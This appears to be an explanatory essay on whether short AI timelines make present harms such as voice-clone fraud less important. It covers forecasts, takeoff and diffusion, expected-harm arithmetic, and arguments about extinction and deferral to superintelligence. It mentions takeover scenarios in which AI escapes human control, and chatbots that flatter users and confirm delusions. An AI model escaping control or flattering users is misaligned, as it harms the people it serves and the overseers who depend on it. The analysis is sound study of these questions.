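# Do short AI timelines make present societal harms less important?

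## What short timelines, takeoff, diffusion and near-term harm mean

Some people who expect AI to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work within a few years conclude that the damage AI does today deserves little of their effort. Suppose an engineer expects superhuman AI in three years and is offered a job fighting AI-driven fraud, such as phone calls that use a clone of someone's voice to ask their parents for money. One friend tells her to decline because superhuman AI will matter far more than fraud and will probably make today's defences obsolete. Another tells her that AI spreads slowly through banks, courts and households, so fraud will go on for years and may wear down the trust a society needs when more powerful systems arrive.

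The friends may mean different things by "superhuman AI in three years". The phrase covers several quite different systems, and predicting when any one of them will arrive isn't the same as predicting when banks or households will change.

### What the current forecasts are about

Short timelines are the expectation that AI will match or exceed top humans at nearly all cognitive work within a few years. AI of roughly this kind is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people disagree widely about what qualifies. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same about his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought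 the announcement premature, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Legg and his fellow directors at the new institute use "AGI" for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and say that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks.

Legg's best-known forecast is about something weaker, "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of this by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI, which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later, so between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. The 2028 forecast is not quite a short timeline in the sense above, because minimal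 AGI would match most people rather than top humans.

Demis Hassabis, the lab's other well-known co-founder, gives an earlier date for what sounds like the harder target. In October 2026 he expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that a newspaper profile from earlier in 2026 gave his estimate as three to five years, but that other outlets cite longer windows, so it is hard to say how far he has moved.

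The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon escapes human control. In late 2025, three of the group's members and two of their critics wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. In it, the three members forecast when strong AGI would arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can do at least as well as top humans, and faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not by 2030, Thomas Larsen by 2033 and Eli Lifland by 2035. Each of these median dates was two to four years later than in April 2025.

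The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians earlier by about a year and a half. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put a 35 to 65% chance on "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is similar to strong AGI. The median falls before 2028 at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end. All of the forecasters also thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, meaning, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

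Much of the update came from one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model run, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They were right to update on such a striking miss. But METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

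The November numbers assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group had not made this clear until the summer, when it acknowledged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its published materials had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, while some authors were explicitly assuming none. It now forecasts what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. The 2025 and 2026 numbers are therefore not strictly comparable, and anyone who expects governments to intervene should expect later dates than the newer forecasts give.

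Even so, short timelines are not a fringe view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

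### The time until AI can do it and the time until the world changes

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that disputes about the danger are still mostly about timelines, though the timelines in dispute have changed. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now many people who are relaxed about catastrophe expect AGI within five or ten years but don't expect it to transform the world soon afterward.

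Takeoff is the period of rapid change once AI can automate research. People measure it either by how capable AI becomes or by how much the outside world changes, and the two measures can give very different answers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the capability measure, the time from AGI to superintelligence. Lifland, in an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, defined a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median one.

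Cotra finds both terms too slippery and prefers to look at the outside world, particularly physical technology. She starts with the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and the like over the last twenty years or so. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring. If the answer is 1, AI has not sped up progress. If it is 10, a decade brings a century's worth of new technology, and if it is 100, a single year does.

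People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will improve itself through software alone and become vastly superhuman within months, while physical technologies such as batteries barely improve. They expect it then to produce inventions in months, weeks or days that would have taken humans centuries. People who expect a "slow" takeoff think the feedback loop must also run through the physical world, because AI has to automate the factories and supply chains it depends on. They therefore expect the acceleration to be more gradual and to become visible before a fully automated scientist exists, but they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science will only make research modestly quicker or keep it from stagnating.

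If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI can probably impose its will on the rest. Otherwise, the race looks much more like other technological races.

This measure can miss social harm, though. Millions of people could lose their jobs, or stop believing anything they hear on the phone, while batteries improve at the same rate as before. Cotra mentions economic output as another measure, which would capture some of this harm but miss most of the lost trust.

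*AI 2027* illustrates how the capability measure can rise sooner than the other one. In Lifland's summary, the scenario's intelligence explosion takes place in 2027 and its industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, in 2028. By 2030, AI systems functionally control everything. Lifland's median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive two years after an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. But he gave roughly a one in five chance that the gap would be ten years or more.

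Subtracting one median forecast date from another gives a misleading estimate of such gaps. In the same interview, Lifland gave medians of 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI, dates he has since brought forward, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Each stage has some chance of taking extremely long, and when two such skewed distributions are added, the slow cases push the median final date later than adding the typical gap would.

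With the two clocks apart, four combinations are possible:

| | Fast change afterwards | Slow change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Short time to the capability** | AI surpasses top experts before 2030, and a year or two later armies, factories and governments work in ways nobody recognises. | AI surpasses top experts before 2030, and in 2035 most hospitals, courts and offices still look familiar. |
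| **Long time to the capability** | Decades of ordinary software improvements end in a sudden upheaval around the middle of the century. | AI seeps into work over a lifetime, as electricity did, and no single year stands out as the turning point. |

The engineer's three-year forecast puts her in the top row. It says nothing about the column.

The cells are not equally likely or independent. Cotra points out that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science, since the same bottlenecks hold back both. The top right cell is the contested one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will build up gradually, but this does not place them in that cell. In the Asterisk essay they agree with their opponents that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the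 next decade. They don't think a laboratory will produce it that way. In their view AGI is a property of a system together with its surroundings, and building it takes a long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace.

Whether "short but slow" is coherent depends on how capable the AI is. It is easy to imagine with Legg's minimal AGI, but if the system by definition learns, adapts and coordinates as well as the best humans, anyone who expects a delay has to explain what would cause it. Cotra suspects that much of the apparent disagreement arises because people with the shortest timelines often have a milder AGI in mind, so they start measuring takeoff earlier and report a longer one.

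### From invention to diffusion

In the slow column, time passes between a model's invention, its sale as a product, its adoption and any change in how people work. For example, a model that spots forged invoices is invented when researchers show that it works on a set of test documents. It becomes a product when a company builds it into software that an insurer can buy, with a price, a support line and a connection to the insurer's records. Adoption is the insurer's decision to start using it, and that may change very little. The insurer pays for a licence and the software flags suspicious claims, but staff still check every claim by hand because nobody yet knows how often the software is wrong.

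Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy and its institutions, including the changes in work, rules and habits needed to use it effectively. For the invoice checker, this would mean insurers reorganising their claims departments around it, regulators deciding whether a flag from the software is enough reason to refuse payment, and courts settling who is liable when it wrongly flags an honest customer. Forgers would also adapt, so some of the work would have to be redone. Improving the underlying model does not make any of these steps much faster.

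Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect roughly this pattern as long as AI falls short of strong AGI. Industries would hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust the systems and build the infrastructure and workflows around them. But an AI company can skip some of these steps by using its own models, including unreleased ones. This is called internal deployment, and it requires neither a product nor a customer.

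### Near-term harm

Near-term societal harm is damage from AI systems that exist now or will exist soon. It includes job loss, fraud, deception, emotional or practical dependence, and weakened institutions. The term applies whenever the damage occurs and however certain or severe it is.

Everyday talk of "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues is much less clear. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected the definitions in use and found that they mixed four distinctions: how capable the AI system is, when its impact comes, how certain that impact is, and how extreme it is. Sometimes a single definition mixed them. One researcher defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI.

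All four are matters of degree, and they come apart as soon as one applies them to particular cases:

| | Cloned-voice fraud | Lasting loss of trust in recordings and news | AI takeover in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability of the system** | Current | Current | Far beyond current |
| **Timing of the impact** | Now | Over a decade or more | Within three years |
| **Certainty** | High | Disputed | Disputed |
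| **Extremity** | Grave for victims, limited for society | Possibly very large | About as large as a harm can be |

On the short timeline in this example, the takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity against its wishes), usually called a "long-term" issue, comes before the "near-term" systems have had their full effect on public trust. More extreme harms also don't always require more capable systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on the subject distinguish decisive risk, which comes from one abrupt event such as a takeover, from accumulative risk, which comes from many smaller harms that together wear down a society's ability to recover.

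This kind of confusion has already wasted people's time. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now, and the argument over dates kept them from discussing that.

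The two labels also leave out some questions. If "near-term" has to mean both today's systems and today's effects, nobody is responsible for asking how today's systems will have changed a society in ten or thirty years, such as whether biased algorithms could entrench inequality beyond repair or how constant data collection affects people's expectations of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists already or soon will, mainly because so few others were working on them.

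## The argument that short timelines make present harms matter less

The friend who told the engineer to turn down the fraud job argued that superhuman AI will matter far more than fraud and will probably make today's defences obsolete. He could have added that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that acts as people intend, would stop the fraud anyway. These are three separate arguments. According to the duration argument, present harms will last only a few more years. According to the stakes argument, extinction would be so much worse that present harms hardly count by comparison. According to the deferral argument, aligned superintelligence will fix present harms later.

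In practice people tend to combine the three. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, is the best-known organisation to reorganise itself around short timelines. In March 2025 it wrote in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that it would put its proactive effort into helping the transition go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change was mostly that it would do less on other problems. It would keep its old articles online but do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Its reasons were that AGI might come much sooner than its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that it had too few researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

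80,000 Hours called this a bet and acknowledged that it would leave other areas more neglected. It did not say that AI's present harms were unimportant. It judges new work by how much it helps AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. A project on deceptive chatbots might well meet that standard, but a job tracing stolen money probably wouldn't.

### Duration: the harm has few years left

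1. A present harm does about the same damage every year.
2. Takeoff is only a few years away.
3. At takeoff the harm ends or stops mattering.
4. So there is little damage left to prevent, and a remedy that starts working after takeoff prevents none of it.

Some of the most careful thinking about this argument comes from animal advocates, whose campaigns often take years to produce results. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West's *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025) looks at pledges by food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. One analysis had assumed that such pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. An alternative schedule that allows for AI cut this to 9 years, and Vaintrob and West thought it was better but oversimplified. They would count any benefit after the AI transformation as roughly zero unless there was a specific reason to expect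 it to last, because both eggs and companies like McDonald's might no longer exist. They didn't think the field should change radically yet, but they wanted it to favour projects that produce results quickly. 80,000 Hours suggests that people in any field consider doing the same.

The argument looks most convincing when we assume the date of takeoff is known. Suppose cloned-voice fraud does 1 unit of harm to society each year until takeoff. If takeoff is certain to come in 2 years, the fraud will do 2 units of harm in total, and a remedy that takes 3 years to start working will prevent none of it.

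Now suppose the date is uncertain, with a 20% chance of takeoff in 2 years, 30% in 5 years and 50% in 20 years. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.9 units. The slow remedy is useless in the 2-year case, but it has 2 years to work in the 5-year case and 17 years in the 20-year case. If the remedy stops the fraud completely once it takes effect, it prevents 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 17 = 9.1 units in expectation.

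| Belief about takeoff | Expected harm | Harm a 3-year remedy prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Certain in 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| Certain in 5 years | 5 | 2 |
| Certain in 20 years | 20 | 17 |
| 20% in 2 years, 30% in 5, 50% in 20 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| 65% in 2 years, 15% in 5, 20% in 20 | 6.05 | 3.7 |

The person in the fourth row thinks takeoff is as likely as not within five years, which is a short timeline by most standards. Yet the expected harm is almost six times what it would be if takeoff were certain in two years. The 20-year case accounts for 10 of the 11.9 units because more fraud happens in 20 years than in two. Anyone who planned for takeoff in exactly five years would miss more than half of the expected harm.

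Short timelines still matter here. Someone who had been sure that takeoff was 20 years away and then adopted the beliefs in the fourth row should cut the value of the slow remedy from 17 units to 9.1, which could easily reverse a close decision. For someone much more confident that takeoff is near, as in the last row, the slow remedy is still worth 3.7 units.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about real forecasts. He looks at a forecast by Kokotajlo in which the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that could transform the world is 2038. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. He then noticed that he gave only a one in five chance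 of transformative AI arriving in that time, so the book kept 80% of its expected value.

Ord thinks governments and academics should prepare much more for AI arriving early, when the world will be least ready. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he would not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Forecasts have also changed since *Broad Timelines*. The November 2026 figures from Lifland and colleagues put far more weight on the next year or so, so these forecasters are now closer to the table's last row than to the row above it.

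The assumption that the harm stays constant is also doubtful, since it could grow or shrink. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else, so harm could grow a great deal before AGI. If the fraud caused 1 unit of harm in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, the expected total in the fourth row would be about 110 units. If banks and families adapted so well that the harm halved every year, the expected total would be only 1.9 units, compared with 1.5 if takeoff were certain in 2 years, so the timing of takeoff would hardly matter. The long scenarios should therefore dominate someone's planning only if they expect the harm to persist.

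All of these figures assume that the harm ends or becomes moot at takeoff. *The future will be weirder than that* defends this assumption for factory farming, arguing that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world unrecognisable, and that there is no plausible future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farms carry on. That is easier to believe if takeoff means change in the outside world. If it means only that AI can do all research, fraud could continue for years while courts and banks catch up. Ten more years of fraud would raise the total in the certain 2-year case from 2 units to 12, more than the expected total in the fourth row.

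Some damage outlasts its cause. If a person kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot, takeoff will not reverse his death. If takeoff goes well and people live much longer, he loses more by dying two years before it than he would have lost in an ordinary century, so short timelines make his death worse. A present harm may also change how takeoff goes, in which case its effects continue afterward.

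A harm could become moot either because everyone dies or because advanced AI fixes the problem. Someone who relies on the first possibility is making an argument close to the stakes version, while someone who relies on the second is already assuming much of what the deferral version has to prove.

### Stakes: extinction outweighs everything else

1. AI could kill everyone, or take control of humanity for good, within a few years.
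2. That would be far worse than anything AI is doing now.
3. Extra work can appreciably lower the chance of it.
4. So that work should come before work on present harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold the first two premises about as strongly as anyone. In *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the book's website, they write that a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. In *The Problem*, their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are less definite about dates. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw the conclusion that people sometimes attribute to them. They say that other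 issues should not be ignored, and that the world is unfortunately big enough for several at once.

The older argument for prioritizing extinction risk depended on people who don't exist yet. Nick Bostrom argued that if humanity survived and settled other star systems, the future could contain more than 10²³ human lives. By this reasoning, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving everyone alive today. This is one argument for longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Many people reject it because they doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead, or that failing to create a person is anything like letting one die.

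Short timelines make the dispute over longtermism less important. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander cited a then-current forecast by Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If the forecast was right, he pointed out, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", which people can object to without caring about the year 30,000. He thought concern for the distant future rarely changed what people should do in practice. By his estimate, a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse was worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost some $30 million to save through the most effective health charities. He thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

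To check this, Lifland compared the costs of various ways to save a life in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), counting only people alive today. He assumed a 10% risk of AI killing everyone, and supposed that spending $100 million a year for thirty years would reduce it to 9.9%. That is $3 billion for 8 million lives, or $375 each. For malaria bed nets, he used an existing estimate of $4,500 per life.

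AI work therefore came out twelve times cheaper. Lifland still called the two roughly equal, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. One commenter added that most of the money would arrive after the best opportunities had gone, when each dollar might do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion. If that applied in full to Lifland's figure, saving a life through AI work would cost between $3,750 and $37,500, and bed nets would usually be cheaper. Alexander replied that his view rested less on such calculations than on a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. This is a mild form of the appeal to the future that he had hoped to avoid.

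Another comment on the post shows how short timelines change the comparison. Lifland had used the risk over a whole century, but by the end of a century almost everyone alive today will have died of something else. A risk in the next five years falls almost entirely on people who already exist. That makes the comparison more favourable to AI work than it was in 2022, provided that five years is enough time to reduce the risk. The argument depends more on the third premise as timelines shorten, and the size of the catastrophe does not support that premise.

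Bed nets are a demanding comparison for the engineer. Most work against fraud prevents financial loss and distress rather than deaths, so it would probably do less good per dollar than bed nets, and AI work could beat it even on fairly pessimistic assumptions. The result might be different for work that prevents suicides or a loss of faith in elections. I don't know of a credible per-dollar estimate for work on AI's present harms, so it's hard to say how large the gap is.

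Governments have less reason to choose between reducing AI risk and addressing present harms. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democratic government cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument, which would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. On their approach, a country should pay for each measure whose benefits exceed its costs, so an anti-fraud programme that passes this test remains worthwhile whatever the country spends on AI risk.

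Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, disputes the second premise in its longtermist form. He argues that Bostrom's numbers make sense for an asteroid because it could leave behind a dead planet from which no one would ever colonise space. If AI systems killed everyone, they would presumably survive and could build their own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but the future would still contain intelligent life, so we can't simply multiply the loss by 10²³.

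This lets one weigh extinction against other things. Barnett would accept a year's delay in AI to reduce the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. He counts a one-point reduction as worth 80 million lives, whereas nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during the decade.

The obvious reply is that the AI civilisation might be worth nothing, because if the systems had no conscious experience, their activity would benefit nobody. Barnett thinks this confuses consciousness with its biological material, and he sees no reason why sophisticated AI systems should lack moral value. But conscious minds could still pursue pointless or cruel goals, so someone who cares about what the future contains, and not just whether anybody is in it, can still regard replacement as an enormous loss. Barnett also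 answers that delay would have to durably change the eventual outcome rather than merely postpone a handover to AI, and he considers that an extraordinarily strong claim.

Even if he is right about replacement, the argument from present lives still holds. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million deaths in expectation, far more than anyone attributes to current AI. Holden Karnofsky, who has mixed feelings about counting lives that would otherwise never exist, takes roughly this position in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*. He would focus on AI risk even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected. He is less convinced about working on very small risks. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low. So once both set the 10²³ figure aside, they disagree mainly about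 how likely the catastrophe is and whether anything will make it less likely.

Barnett's position also shows a risk of dropping future generations from the argument. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of longtermism, replied to Alexander that some people, if told only that AI would be hugely important, would think about how it could benefit them, judge the risk small by comparison, and try to speed it up.

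### Deferral: superintelligence will fix it

1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. If it is misaligned it will take over, and work on other problems will have been wasted.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve those problems far better than they can now.
4. So everything except alignment can wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, present this argument to show where it fails, but they accept it in some cases. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, then searching for new drugs by hand helps only until that AI arrives, because its results will far exceed anything found earlier. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late.

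Much of the engineer's work might be like searching for drugs by hand. If she spends two years writing software that recognises cloned voices, a far better program may replace it in the third year. But stopping fraud in the meantime is still a benefit, even if a misaligned system takes over afterwards, so "wasted" in the second premise is too strong.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what "alignment" means. In a discussion of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), a reader told Michael Dickens, who favours pausing AI development, that if someone solved alignment in full, superintelligence would probably solve the rest. Dickens answered that people use the word both for AI that works out what is right and does it, and for AI that does what people want. He thinks almost everyone in the field is working on the second kind. A superintelligence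 that obeys people who don't care about fraud victims will not stop the fraud. Dickens's own example is factory farming, which continues even though moral philosophers almost unanimously condemn it.

Dickens thinks ordinary research has no hope of solving problems such as permanent mass unemployment and the welfare of AI systems within a decade. If timelines are short, he would rather stop AI development than have people research all such problems now. Someone can therefore reject deferral and still think much present work is futile.

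Even a superintelligence that people want to use for good may come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several conditions under which waiting fails, and each can be applied to a harm that AI is already causing.

**Some harms may come before AI can fix them.** MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI may disrupt how a society reasons before anyone can use AI to repair the damage. They also fear that someone could seize control of a country or a company using AI well short of superintelligence. That person would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

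Political deception by AI meets this condition, since it is already happening. It may lead people to believe more falsehoods, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the opposite danger, that people will become so suspicious of clever arguments that they reject good advice too. That would be particularly bad for anyone relying on deferral, because a superintelligence's advice can't help people who have learned to ignore it. However, in one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. It's possible that AI will restore trust about as fast as it reduces it.

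**Early decisions last.** Governments are now negotiating norms for autonomous weapons, which may determine how many drones they build later. They are also likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last big one has lasted almost sixty years. The case is less clear for emotional dependence on chatbots. Companies and legislators are deciding how aggressively chatbots may be designed to keep lonely people talking, and the habits they form now could carry over to much more persuasive systems. But a consumer rule is far easier to change than a treaty among sixty countries, so waiting probably does less harm here.

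**Some things take years even with a superintelligent adviser.** Institutions and treaties need negotiation, people need training, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse care most about the slow turnover of leaders, since it determines who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives. Job loss also fits the condition well. A superintelligence could design an excellent support system for people whose occupations had disappeared, perhaps within hours, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and officials would have to find the claimants and pay them. If the layoffs come quickly, people will need that support before governments can set it up.

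**Agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win the AI race.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They could therefore agree now that the winner will share, whereas afterwards the winner would have no reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

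The same reasoning applies when officials use AI to watch journalists and political opponents. Each party now has some reason to support strict limits, because its rivals could control those tools after the next election. A party that expected superintelligence to keep it in power would have no such reason. Of the harms considered here, I'd be least willing to leave this one for later.

**Work done now can make help from superintelligence arrive sooner.** During very rapid progress, a few months could make a large difference. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants who handle sensitive material can't easily use the best models. If fraud investigators face similar restrictions, someone could start now on the security checks and contracts that would let them use better systems as soon as those systems exist.

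Work now can also affect what sort of AI adviser people get. Chatbots already harm users by flattering them and confirming their delusions, and a superintelligence that did the same to a president would do much more harm. Companies already write specifications for how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that norms set in these documents could carry over to later systems. Finally, early work can affect who gets the help. A family that receives a scam call imitating their daughter's voice gains little from a superintelligence that only the bank may consult, and a small group is hard to hold to account when only its members have access to the best advice.

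So the engineer might be right to leave the detection software to future AI, but wrong to also leave it the question of which bank has to refund the victims.

### Which timelines to plan for

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide which future to prepare for. A common view is that people should focus on very short timelines, because few others are preparing for them and the risk of AI takeover is highest if they prove correct. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, questioned this view in a January 2026 note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. The note defines leverage as how much good a given effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

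Forethought divides the good that people can do for the long-term future into two kinds, each of them a product:

- **Takeover impact** is how far someone reduces the probability of AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** is how much better someone makes the future that follows if there is no takeover, multiplied by the probability that there is none.

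Improving a society's ability to tell true from false and preventing coups carried out with AI both belong mainly to the second kind. Looking at only one factor in either product can be misleading. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then rules for a thousand years, and excellent institutions achieve nothing if AI systems overthrow them.

The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, an American company that already leads the field very probably does it first, the world looks much as it does now, and few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely. Capabilities then rise very fast, mostly through better software. If it happens by the end of 2035, people have had about a decade to get used to AI, and its benefits have begun to show, as have harms including propaganda and a greater risk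 of engineered pandemics. The United States probably still leads, but China may not be far behind, and progress after automation is slower. If it happens by 2045, AI is deeply integrated into the economy, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is slower still.

Two of the group, Mia and Will, then estimated how good the future would be in each case if there were no AI takeover. They multiplied the probabilities of avoiding four kinds of failure:

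| Estimates by Mia / Will | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to combine different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
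| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

By Mia's figures, the future is 29% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Will's figures put the difference at 54%, and Forethought rounds the range to 30–50%. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. The published advantage of 2035 over 2045 is larger, at 58 to 93%, but the upper figure seems to contain an error. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would lower her estimate of the advantage to roughly 75%.

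Forethought attributes the lower value of the 2027 future mainly to the risk that a handful of people will seize power, and the lower value of the 2045 future mainly to the greater influence of China and other authoritarian states. In the table, though, the largest differences between 2027 and 2035 are in the rows about values and reflection. Concentrated power presumably affects those rows too, since with fewer rulers there is less chance that any of them has good values. But those rows are also the most speculative. The two estimators' probabilities that people with good enough values will hold power differ by more than a factor of three.

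One argument against longer timelines is that the years before superintelligence may be dangerous. Early AI might make engineered pandemics more likely each year until more advanced AI can prevent them, and the great powers may be especially likely to fight while each fears losing the race. If so, it is better to get through this period quickly. The estimated effect is small. Longer timelines lower the chance of avoiding such catastrophes from 97% to 95% in Mia's estimates and from 98.5% to 95.5% in Will's.

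Forethought also had to judge whether it is good for AI at the current level to spread for another decade or two before the critical moment. AI tools might improve government decisions, but propaganda might make it harder to agree on good policies. Forethought "weakly" expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. Someone who thinks present harms accumulate faster than society can adapt would reverse that judgement, and might then value the 2035 and 2045 futures less.

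When the second factor is included, the advice depends on a person's role. Efforts to prevent takeover probably have the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on the shorter end of that range, because even with more money, new people can't be trained quickly enough to replace them. Funders should focus on the longer end, because their resources may grow by then. Much of the money comes from the effective altruism community, which has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also be spending more by then, so the best opportunities might already be taken.

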